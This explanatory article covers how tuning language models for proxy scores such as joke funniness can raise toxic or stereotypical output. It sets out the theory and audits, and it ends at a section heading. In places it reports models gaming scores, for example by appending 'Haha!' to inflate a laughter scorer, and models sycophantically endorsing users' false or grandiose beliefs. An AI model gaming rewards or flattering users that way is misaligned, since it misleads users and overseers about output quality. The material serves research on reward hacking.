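# How optimising a language model for a score such as humour can raise harmful output, and what can separate the two

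## How language models are tuned to raise a score

A language model is a computer program that produces text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It picks each one at random, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far, so the same request for a joke usually produces a different joke each time. Developers use this variety to steer models towards output that people value, such as accurate answers, persuasive advertisements or funny jokes. To automate this, they need a number for every output. Nobody can measure funniness directly, so they use a proxy score, a number that stands in for the quality they want. For a joke, it might be the number of upvotes that a program predicts the joke would get on an internet forum. Optimising a model for the score means making high-scoring outputs more frequent.

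Tuning a model to raise a score can have harmful side effects. Humour is a good example because a joke can be both funny and cruel. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reported that, across six models, the automatic scorers tended to give higher marks to jokes containing stereotypes or toxic language. Coupling is this kind of statistical link between the proxy score and harm across the outputs a model can produce, so that raising one moves the other. The harm might come from a faulty score, from an audience that enjoys offensive jokes, or from the tuning itself, and these causes need different remedies.

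### From one set-up to a tuned model

An invented joke might begin, "My Irish colleague has raised the bar for the whole office." The base model, meaning the model before it is optimised for the score, might complete it with "Now only tall people can hang up their coats" or "It used to stop serving at five." The serving punchline relies on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman. Dogra and colleagues print a real punchline from the open model OLMo-2 7B that relies on the same stereotype and puns on "bar" as a standard and as a pub counter. Suppose a humour scorer, meaning any automatic system for rating funniness, gives the coat punchline 1 point and the serving punchline 2.

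The simplest way to use those scores is best-of-N selection, which means drawing N punchlines from the model, scoring them all and keeping the best one. The model does not change. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, notes that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, where extra computing produces a better answer. Dogra and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of five punchlines for each set-up. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) describe their entry in a joke-writing competition. They generated 50 candidates per task with three commercial models, discarded invalid jokes and near-duplicates, and used a model of human preferences to pick the best of the rest. Human voters placed their system first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

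N sets the optimisation pressure, which is the strength of the push towards a higher score. If no scores tie, the highest-scoring of five candidates falls on average at the 83rd percentile of the base model's outputs for that set-up, and the highest-scoring of 50 at the 98th. A larger draw is also more likely to include rare outputs. A punchline that the base model produces once in a hundred attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing among five candidates and nearly a 40 per cent chance among 50. If the scorer rates that punchline highest, it is selected whenever it appears.

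Developers can make the change permanent by running the same selection over many set-ups and fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring punchlines, just as they would on examples written by people. The model then produces similar punchlines on the first attempt, without a scorer. Lambert calls this by its usual name, "rejection sampling", and reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. He distinguishes between keeping the best output for each prompt and pooling all the outputs to keep the highest scores overall. The two rules can have different effects. In his worked example with five prompts, pooling takes two outputs from one prompt and none from another. For jokes, pooling would fill the training set with whichever topics score well most easily.

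In reinforcement learning, the model produces a batch of outputs, a scorer marks them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted model then produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, used this method to train a model for humorous conversation, comparing conversations in groups of eight over 200 training steps per run.

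The scorer in such training is often a reward model, a model trained on human or machine preferences to give each output a score. In the standard recipe people see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one. The training program then fits a score r so that score differences predict the choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With our invented scores, the one-point gap between the punchlines would mean that people prefer the serving joke in 73 per cent of comparisons. A two-point gap would mean 88 per cent. People may choose a joke for its wit or its spite, and both raise the same score.

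Left to itself, reinforcement learning can drive a model into repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a training term that charges the model for moving away from the base model's distribution of outputs. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training maximises

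average score − (1/β) × KL(tuned model ‖ base model)

where the KL term is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the tuned probability divided by the base probability. A punchline that has become ten times as likely counts about 2.3 in that average, and one whose probability has not changed counts zero. The number β plays the part that N played before: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the greater the optimisation pressure. The ideal solution multiplies each output's base probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At β = 1 the odds of the serving punchline against the coat punchline rise by a factor of 2.7, and at β = 3 by a factor of about 20. Real training only approximates this.

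The penalty measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original model, regardless of content. Making a slur ten times as likely adds as much to the penalty as making an innocent pun ten times as likely, if both end up equally common. A stronger penalty can slow a drift towards harmful jokes, but it will also slow a drift towards harmless funny ones.

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a result that best-of-N asymptotically optimises the same penalised objective as reinforcement learning. Experiments on best-of-N are therefore some guide to the effects of reinforcement learning, though Lambert points out that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point.

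### Turning funniness into a number

One common source of the score is Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down. Researchers have collected more than 550,000 jokes, with their votes, from its jokes forum. Dogra and colleagues trained a regressor, a model that outputs a number, to predict log(upvotes + 1) from the text of a joke. With the logarithm, going from 0 to 9 upvotes counts for as much as going from 9 to 99, which keeps a few viral jokes from dominating. On jokes held back from training, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real values, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation.

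Some of the remainder has little to do with how funny a joke is, because votes also reflect how visible a post was and when it appeared, as Tikhonov and Ivanov warn. Taste also differs between audiences. Tikhonov and Ivanov's preference model, trained on pairs of Reddit jokes, picked the more popular joke 83 per cent of the time on Reddit data, but it matched the preferences of two other groups of human judges only 52 and 51 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Their model differs in kind from the upvote regressor, but the result is a good reason to treat any Reddit-trained score as a measure of what Reddit users find funny until someone has checked it on other audiences.

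A developer can also skip the training and prompt a large language model to judge. Dogra and colleagues allowed one to give each joke only three labels, "Not Funny", "Amusing" or "Hilarious". These labels allow only coarse distinctions, and the judge rated more than two thirds of the jokes "Hilarious", so its scores separated the jokes even less. Such judges also don't reliably share human taste. When Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a language model which of two jokes was better, with no further guidance, it matched the human choice only 32 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset.

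Larson scored conversation by predicted laughter. A second language model, the "audience", continues the conversation as another participant. The score is the logarithm of the probability that its next reply begins with a laugh, rescaled to run from 0 (about one chance in a hundred million) to 1 (certainty). The method needs no votes and can respond to context, which matters for remarks that are funny only in a particular conversation. But in transcripts of people talking, laughter tends to follow laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of a laugh by nearly 600. Laughter from the conversation partner also raised the score, whether or not the model had said anything amusing. Larson then stripped laughter from the text before scoring it, which stopped the tricks he had listed but missed some others, such as the emoticon "xD".

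He also tried to score surprise directly, by testing whether a reply departed from the expected continuation but still fit a version with a twist. Witty replies passed 12 times in 50 and replies with their words in random order passed 13, so he abandoned the test.

### Measuring harm

Researchers also need to score harm, which here means stereotyping, toxicity (insulting, hateful or abusive language), deception, false claims and harmful encouragement. They mostly measure stereotyping and toxicity with harm detectors, which are classifiers or prompted models that label text as toxic or stereotypical. A classifier is typically a small language model trained on labelled examples to output the probability that a new text is harmful. A prompted detector works like the prompted humour judge, but with labels such as "Not Toxic", "Mild Toxic" and "Severe Toxic".

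The two kinds of detector can give very different results. When Dogra and colleagues ran both on the same collection of jokes, the classifier flagged 70.9 per cent as toxic and the prompted model 34.6 per cent. Whether most of a model's jokes count as toxic may therefore depend on the detector. Comparisons that use a single detector, such as between jokes with high and low humour scores, are safer, as long as its errors are not correlated with the humour score.

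Toxicity detectors may mistake grim subjects for abuse. In a separate test, Dogra and colleagues ran a prompted detector, Llama-3.3-70B, over serious news headlines before any model had turned them into satire. It flagged about 82 per cent of them as toxic. News is full of death, crime and war, so the detector was most likely responding to those subjects rather than to abuse. Lambert describes a similar mistake by chatbots in 2023, which refused to explain how to "kill" a process, or stop a program, on a Linux computer. If dark subjects also raise humour scores, they will account for some of the apparent link between humour and toxicity.

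Other harms do not show in the wording. An evaluator has to know the truth to catch a false claim. Shapira and colleagues use prompts in which the user reveals a belief already known to be false, and count how often the model's reply endorses it. To detect deception, an evaluator has to compare what the model told someone with the information it had, such as the product description behind a sales pitch. Whether encouragement is harmful depends on who is asking. Lambert recounts an exchange from April 2025 in which a user told GPT-4o, then OpenAI's widely used chat model, that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied with admiration. A toxicity classifier would not flag that reply. Rates of toxic jokes and false claims therefore have no common scale, and a low rate of one is no evidence about the other.

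### Over-optimisation and coupling

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. When language models are tuned, this usually leads to over-optimisation, in which a proxy score is pushed so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. The classic demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so that the true score was always available, and optimised language models against imperfect proxies for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result: the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, then declined. This happened under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Using a model as the gold standard gave a clean curve but leaves open where the score would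 peak with human judges.

Over-optimisation and coupling are easy to confuse because both bring something unwanted as the score rises. A model that ends every reply with "Haha!" to get a higher score from Larson's unprotected scorer is over-optimised, because its score rises while its jokes get worse. The serving punchline is an example of coupling. It may score higher because many people would laugh harder at it, in which case the joke gets both funnier and more harmful, and the scorer is right about the funniness but does not measure the harm.

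Over-optimisation begins after a period when the proxy works as intended, so a developer can sometimes avoid it by stopping early. Coupling, by contrast, takes effect from the start. Shapira and colleagues prove that even slight optimisation pressure increases a behaviour that covaries positively with the score among the base model's outputs.

Measuring only the proxy score and the harm does not show whether the output is getting funnier. That requires funniness ratings from people whose votes did not go into the score. If those ratings fall while harm rises, a better humour scorer may make the output both funnier and less harmful. If the ratings rise along with harm, a more accurate scorer will keep selecting the harmful jokes, and may select more of them.

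## Theory of when a higher score brings more harm

Tuning a model for a score increases harm if the outputs that become more common are, on balance, more harmful than those that become rarer. Shapira and colleagues turned this into an exact formula. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their proof covers any behaviour an evaluator can rate with a number, including toxicity in jokes.

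### From reweighting to covariance

Take one set-up and all the punchlines that the base model might produce for it. Let h be 1 if a punchline is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let r be its score. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each punchline's base probability by e^(βr) / Z, where the rescaling constant Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's outputs. The harm rate of the tuned model is then

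average(h × e^(βr)) / Z

where the average is again over the base model's outputs. Subtracting the base model's own harm rate, average(h), gives

change in harm = (average(h × e^(βr)) − average(h) × average(e^(βr))) / Z

The part above the division sign is the definition of a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. So

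change in harm = Cov(h, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is always positive, so harm rises exactly when e^(βr) is larger on average for harmful punchlines than for harmless ones. Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to derive the smallest harm penalty (an amount subtracted from the score of harmful outputs) that would cancel the rise.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, which leaves a simpler rule:

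change in harm ≈ β × Cov(h, r)

Because h is either 0 or 1, this covariance has two factors. If p is the base model's harm rate,

Cov(h, r) = p(1 − p) × reward gap

where the reward gap is the mean score of harmful outputs minus the mean score of harmless ones, for the same prompt. The gap sets the direction of the change. The factor p(1 − p) limits its size, because a model that almost never produces harm gives training very little to amplify. The factor is 0.25 when half the outputs are harmful, 0.09 at 10 per cent and about 0.001 at one in a thousand. For Shapira and colleagues this means that a model sure of its facts, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy to amplify. The comfort is mostly in absolute numbers, though. Tuning multiplies the odds of harm by the same amount whether harm starts out common or rare, so a rate of one in a thousand can still nearly triple.

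When reading an audit, it matters whether the link between score and harm holds among outputs for the same prompt. Suppose that jokes about nationalities get higher scores than jokes about kettles and contain more stereotypes. A large mixed collection of jokes would then show a link between score and harm, even if stereotyped jokes scored no higher than others on the same topic. Training on the score would not increase harm through that link, because the user chooses the topic. The link would matter only if a developer pooled the outputs for all prompts before selecting the highest-scoring ones, because jokes about nationalities would then be selected more often than jokes about kettles.

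Best-of-N selection follows a similar formula. Let U be an output's percentile in the base model's score distribution, written as a fraction. An output wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1), and

change in harm = N × Cov(h, U^(N−1))

Picking the highest-scoring of five candidates makes an output at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely as before. With 50 candidates, that output falls to 0.29 times its base probability, while one at the 99th percentile becomes about 31 times as likely. As the number of candidates grows, the result depends more on which outputs score highest. This selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so taking the logarithm of every score would change nothing, though it could change a great deal in training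 with a KL penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 per cent of the base model's jokes are harmful. Scores for harmful and harmless jokes each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but harmful jokes score 0.5 higher on average. The two curves overlap so much that a random harmful joke outscores a random harmless one only 64 per cent of the time.

Tuning multiplies the odds of harm by e^(0.5β), so harm rises to 15.5 per cent at β = 1, 23.2 per cent at β = 2 and 45.1 per cent at β = 4. The simple rule for small β gives 14.5 per cent at β = 1, close to the exact figure, but only 28 per cent at β = 4. Best-of-N selection on the same jokes raises harm to about 16 per cent with five candidates and about 24 per cent with 50.

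Now suppose that harmful jokes score 0.2 *lower* on average but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. They fail more often, but they are also nearly three times as likely as harmless jokes to score above 3. The reward gap is negative, so the simple rule predicts that tuning will reduce harm.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Harm rate if harmful jokes score 0.5 higher | Harm rate if harmful jokes score 0.2 lower but vary more |
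|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 62.8% |

In the second case, harm falls slightly at first, but above β ≈ 0.91 it is higher than in the base model. By β = 4 it is much higher than in the first case. At β = 1 the difference is 0.2 percentage points, too small to detect reliably with 10,000 jokes from each model, so a developer who tested there might conclude that it was safe to optimise further for the score.

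Repeating the measurement during training would give an earlier warning. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as β increases, harm changes at a rate equal to the covariance between harm and score among the outputs of the model *as tuned so far*. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives an equivalent rule for the share of any fixed set of cases. In the second example, the gap among the tuned model's own jokes turns positive at β ≈ 0.45. A developer who measured it again at β = 0.5 would find that more pressure would add harm, although the harm rate was still below 10 per cent.

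Unusual outputs can also turn a rise in harm into a fall. Shapira and colleagues give a case in which every harmful output scores 1 and nearly all harmless ones score 0, but a few harmless ones score much higher. If one harmless joke in a hundred scores 5, a harm rate of 10 per cent rises to 14 per cent at β = 0.5, then drops to 0.4 per cent at β = 2 because the high-scoring harmless jokes come to dominate the output. The average score of each group therefore predicts only the effect of weak tuning, while the effect of strong tuning depends on which group has more of the exceptional scores.

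### How people's choices create the gap

When the score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices, the reward gap comes from those choices. In the standard recipe, the difference between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues show that if people's preferences fit this recipe and the developer has unlimited data, the reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, which are pairs where one response shows the unwanted behaviour and the other does not.

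A mild preference for harmful jokes can more than double the harm rate. If the odds in mixed pairs averaged 62 to 38 in favour of the harmful joke, the gap would be about 0.5, the same as in the first example, which had this result at β = 2.

However, a majority preference for harmful responses does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose that nine in ten harmful jokes are mildly offensive and beat harmless ones 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is vile and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Harmful jokes then win 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but the vile ones lose so heavily that the average log-odds falls just below zero. Shapira and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the winning percentage can mislead.

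With the same numbers, tuning soon eliminates the vile jokes but makes the mildly offensive ones more common, if all the harmless jokes have the same score. The harm rate rises from 10 per cent to 13 per cent at β = 1 and 18 per cent at β = 2, even though the gap is slightly negative. An evaluation that counted only the worst jokes would show an improvement while the overall harm rate rose.

Real preferences rarely fit the standard recipe exactly. For instance, people may prefer joke A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if the bias in mixed pairs is large enough compared with the reward model's fitting error. They also show, with an example of four responses, that the gap can have the wrong sign when the bias is smaller.

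They suggest that people might favour agreement over accuracy because an agreeing answer feels kinder or because the person judging holds the same false belief. They conjecture that, if the second reason is important, reward models would be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers.

### Tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions, adding a user's mistaken view to each. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

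On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher mean score. The share was similar for three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

They next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. Sycophancy increased with N where the gap was positive and decreased where it was negative. Across all the prompts, that model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

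Part of this result was expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and then selected the answers. The more informative finding is that a gap measured on answers written to instructions predicted the direction of change for answers that another model wrote without them. It's less clear how much of the gap came from agreement itself, because the instructions may also have made the answers more encouraging or confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Their tests also concern false beliefs, so they support the mechanism but don't show that any humour scorer has a positive gap.

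Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a closely related result without assuming ideal training. They consider a single training update and define w as an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the text, such as whether a joke contains a slur,

change in the trait = Cov(w, trait)

This is a case of the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for the effect of natural selection on a population's average traits. A trait can spread because it tends to occur alongside one that selection favours, even if it gives no advantage itself.

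Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They tested the models on 512 questions where the suggestion was always wrong. The models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones.

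The covariance closely matched the measured change throughout. This confirms that the quantities can be estimated from samples, but the covariance is of little use for predicting the change, because w is known only after the update.

A correct scorer would have given no reward for following a suggestion on any of the test questions, so the reward gap there was zero or negative. Shapira and colleagues' formula, applied to those questions alone, would not predict that the model would follow suggestions more often. It did so because it had learned the habit on other questions, where following the suggestion was often rewarded. In a real model, the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so training on one prompt can change behaviour on another. A zero or negative gap on the prompts a developer tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests. The experiment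 also shows that a fully accurate score can still encourage an unwanted habit.

### Harm by omission

Harm can also grow because the score leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes but rewards a system for only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so beyond some point, increasing one reduces another.

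Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer wants to maximise the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by capping the sum of the four squared values at 100. The best allocation gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the designer scores only revenue and engagement quality, and no value can fall below zero, the highest score comes from raising those two to about 7.1 each and reducing diversity and well-being to zero. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

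The general result holds because the system can raise its score whenever an unscored attribute is above its minimum. It can reduce that attribute and use the freed resource to increase a scored one. The score is therefore at its highest only when every unscored attribute is at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people are certain to end up worse off than at the start if two further conditions hold. The first is that the unscored attributes can fall far enough, and the second is that extreme trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, for instance because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before. This happens whichever attributes the designer scores and however the system optimises them. The loss disappears if the system has to keep the unscored attributes at their original levels.

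*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that such distortions are structurally inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about. It builds on a 1991 economics result by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. It proposes an index, calculated from the reward model, to predict before deployment which qualities will suffer and how badly.

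In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, though, the loss requires a trade-off, and some tasks involve one more often than others. A sales pitch of fixed length has one, since a sentence about a product's defects takes the place of a sentence about its benefits. A joke may not have one, because if a language model can write a pun without a stereotype that is as funny as the best one with a stereotype, leaving harm out of the score need not lead to harmful jokes.

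A trade-off of this kind may not show up in measurements of the base model. Early in training, a better-written sales pitch might be both more persuasive and more accurate, because the weakest pitches are muddled about everything. The reward gap for false claims would then be negative, and tuning would reduce them. Once the writing had little room to improve, leaving out the product's defects would be one of the few remaining ways to raise the score. False or misleading claims would then increase, even though the base-model measurements had suggested they would fall.

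### Extreme scores and the KL penalty

Developers also hope that the KL penalty will limit the damage from a faulty score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether it does depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and study how true quality changes as optimisation proceeds.

The errors have light tails if very large ones are extremely rare, as in a bell curve. They have heavy tails if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy tails, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. Suppose one output in a million is gibberish to which a faulty scorer gives a million points. If the model instead produced it once in a thousand outputs, the average score would rise by about 1,000, even though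 the other 999 outputs were no better than before. The KL divergence would be only about 0.006, compared with 2 for tuning ordinary bell-curve scores at β = 2.

This result shows what a model could do, but training might not find such a solution. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the distance from the base model would both keep growing.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random text fragments and some written by a chat model, and searched for text with abnormally high scores. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. Producing the best sequence from the search 1 per cent of the time would have added only 0.026 to the average score, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They did not search all possible text, so rarer failures could exist. *Tail-Aware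 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to add heavy-tailed signals artificially.

Some humour scores cannot have this problem because they have an upper limit. Larson's laughter score has a maximum of 1, and a three-label judge has a top label.

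Optimisation can still do harm when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, but they think errors in practice are not independent. In their example, a scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but makes light-tailed errors about average ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to average outputs that the scorer overrates, so the strongest selection does not improve quality.

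Coupling requires no extreme errors either. Both cases in the table above use bell-curve scores, and harm still reaches 45 and 63 per cent.

### Three sources of coupling

The covariance formula gives the same result whatever makes harmful jokes score well. The cause matters for choosing a remedy.

The scorer may overrate shocking text. A scorer trained on upvotes might learn that popular jokes often contain swear words, and then give higher scores to jokes with swearing even when the swearing makes them no funnier to anyone. The link between score and harm would then come from the scorer's error, and a more accurate scorer would weaken it.

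The audience may really prefer the harmful content, in which case a more accurate scorer will not weaken the link between score and harm. Shapira and colleagues lean towards this explanation for sycophancy, describing it as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure to model them. A developer would then have to give up some of what the audience likes, or find harmless jokes that it likes as much.

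A third possibility is that one style produces both the high scores and the harm. Suppose that a fifth of the base model's jokes are roasts, which insult their target. Roasts score one point higher than other jokes, and 30 per cent of them are harmful, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Within each style, harmful and harmless jokes score the same. The overall harm rate is again 10 per cent, and the overall reward gap is 0.44, almost as large as in the first worked example. Tuning raises the harm rate to 15 per cent at β = 1 and 21 per cent at β = 2, much as before. Because it does so only by producing more roasts, the harm rate cannot exceed 30 per cent, the rate among roasts, at any β. At β = 4 it is 28 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the first example.

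If the audience enjoys the style of a roast and gains nothing from the stereotypes that come with it, a developer could in principle keep the roasts and remove the harm without lowering the score. To test this, a researcher can compare the scores of harmful and harmless jokes in the same style. If the scores no longer differ, the style explains why harmful jokes scored higher. If harmful jokes still score higher, independent ratings of funniness can show whether the scorer is faulty or the audience finds those jokes funnier.

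### Limits of the theory

The formulas of Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum for every prompt. Real training stops early, uses limited samples and carries habits learned on one prompt over to others, as the arithmetic experiment showed. The formulas therefore predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size in percent.

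The theory also depends on a reliable measure of harm. If the detector misclassifies grim subjects as abuse, even the sign of the measured gap may be wrong.

Reweighting cannot produce an output that has zero probability in the base model, because zero multiplied by any e^(βr) is still zero. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a fixed list of possible responses, where the level of a trait that no response displayed could not change. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but text that never appears in a sample is never scored. If training on sarcastic put-downs led a model to write a kind of abuse that it had practically never produced before, measuring the reward gap beforehand would have given no warning, because there would have been no examples to score.

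## What audits of automatic humour scorers find

An auditor tests whether a humour scorer has a positive reward gap by collecting jokes from a model, scoring each one for humour and for harm, and checking whether the two scores rise together. Dogra and colleagues did this with six open models and about 15 million jokes, and concluded that maximising funniness favours harmful content. Their published figures support that conclusion better for toxicity than for stereotyping, and the effects are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests.

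### How the audit worked

Dogra and colleagues took the set-ups from the Reddit joke collection. They used a classifier to pick out stereotypical jokes, removed the punchlines, and discarded any set-up that the classifier still flagged. They then drew 10,000 from the rest. Since these set-ups looked neutral, any stereotype in a finished joke should come from the model's punchline. The model could easily write such a punchline, because each set-up had once led to a stereotypical joke.

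The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Mistral Small 24B and three sizes of OLMo-2. Each wrote five punchlines per set-up, for a total of 300,000 jokes. The models then repeated the task in the styles of 50 famous comedians, producing another 15 million.

The regressor trained on Reddit upvotes and the prompted judge with its three labels rated the jokes for humour. A prompted detector also sorted the jokes into three levels of stereotyping and three of toxicity. Of the jokes generated without a comedian's persona, it labelled 57.8 per cent at least subtly stereotypical and 34.6 per cent at least mildly toxic.

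These rates can't be generalised to everyday requests for jokes, because the set-ups were not a random sample. The separate stereotype classifier flagged 54.9 per cent, but it was also used to choose the set-ups. Some of them may have scored just below its threshold, so that almost any punchline would push them over it.

High base rates affect how much tuning could raise harmful output. The factor p(1 − p) from the covariance formula is about 0.24 for stereotyping and 0.23 for toxicity, close to its maximum of 0.25, so a positive reward gap on these set-ups would have nearly its largest possible effect in percentage points.

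### Humour scores by level of harm

Both scorers gave their lowest or nearly lowest scores to the harmless jokes. The regressor's averages include only the highest-scoring of the five punchlines for each set-up.

| Level assigned by the prompted detector | Mean score from the upvote regressor | Share the judge labelled "Hilarious" |
|---|---|---|
| Not stereotypical | 0.834 | 68.7% |
| Subtly stereotypical | 0.869 | 67.9% |
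| Strongly stereotypical | 0.891 | 80.9% |
| Not toxic | 0.844 | 62.1% |
| Mildly toxic | 0.863 | 90.5% |
| Severely toxic | 0.900 | 83.0% |

The regressor's average score rises by about 7 per cent from the lowest level of harm to the highest, for both kinds of harm. It rises in all six models, by 4 to 9 per cent for strong stereotypes and 4 to 8 per cent for severe toxicity. The pattern is less regular at the middle levels, and in three models mildly toxic jokes score slightly below harmless ones.

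The abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 21 per cent. The upper end seems to come from a single comparison, in which Mistral Small's mildly toxic jokes averaged 1.014 and its harmless ones 0.843, a difference of 20 per cent. The same model's severely toxic jokes scored only 4 per cent higher than the harmless ones.

Percentages are also an awkward way to describe this score because it is a logarithm. Dogra and colleagues do not state the base. Weller and Seppi (2020), who introduced the Reddit collection in *The rJokes Dataset*, trained similar models on what appear to be natural logarithms. Their correlation was similar but their errors were more than twice as large, which would fit if Dogra and colleagues used base 10. If so, 0.834 corresponds to 5.8 predicted upvotes and 0.891 to 6.8, so a strong stereotype goes with about one extra predicted upvote. On the forum, the median joke has 5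 upvotes, and the middle half of jokes range from 1 to 20.

Tuning can exploit a gap as small as one upvote if the scores of a model's own punchlines differ little for other reasons. Dogra and colleagues do not report how widely those scores vary within a set-up, so their averages are not enough to predict what tuning would do.

The prompted judge's humour labels correlated weakly with its stereotype labels (+0.10) and its toxicity labels (+0.21). With 300,000 jokes, these correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance. Squaring them suggests that stereotyping accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the humour labels and toxicity for about 4 per cent.

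Part of the correlation may come from the labelling method. The same kind of prompt produced all three labels, so a model that gives high ratings on any scale would tend to label the same jokes hilarious, stereotypical and toxic. Such labels can also depend on more than a joke's wording. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) varied the speaker and the person addressed while holding the rest constant. Models labelled jokes from privileged speakers malicious up to 64.7 per cent more often. The jokes in Dogra and colleagues' audit have no stated speaker, so the detector classified them without that information.

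### What keeping the "Hilarious" jokes would do

A developer who used the judge to filter jokes would want to know how filtering changes the mix. According to the abstract, stereotypical jokes appear 11 to 28 per cent more often among those the judge marked funny, and the introduction gives the upper part of that range, 21 to 28 per cent, for toxic jokes. Those figures match differences in the last column of the table above, where 83.0 and 90.5 per cent of toxic jokes earned the top label, "Hilarious", against 62.1 per cent of harmless ones. They therefore measure how much more often toxic jokes are rated "Hilarious" than harmless ones, not what share of "Hilarious" jokes are toxic.

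Dogra and colleagues do not calculate the second quantity, but readers can work it out from their paper. They publish the distribution of humour labels at each level of harm and the distribution of harm within each humour label. Dividing one by the other gives the overall mix, which agrees with the base rates they report elsewhere.

By this calculation, keeping only the "Hilarious" jokes raises the toxic share from about 34.5 to 42.2 per cent. The stereotypical share rises only slightly, from about 57.7 to 58.7 per cent, because strong stereotypes rise from 16.0 to 18.4 per cent while subtle ones fall from 41.7 to 40.3 per cent.

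The filter is weak, since about 70 per cent of all jokes pass it, but a three-label judge allows no stricter one because no joke can score above "Hilarious". If the same proportions held for every set-up, 42.2 per cent would also be the limit for ideal training on these labels, however high the optimisation pressure. The upvote regressor has no such ceiling, so tuning on it could in principle exceed 42.2 per cent.

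### Differences between set-ups

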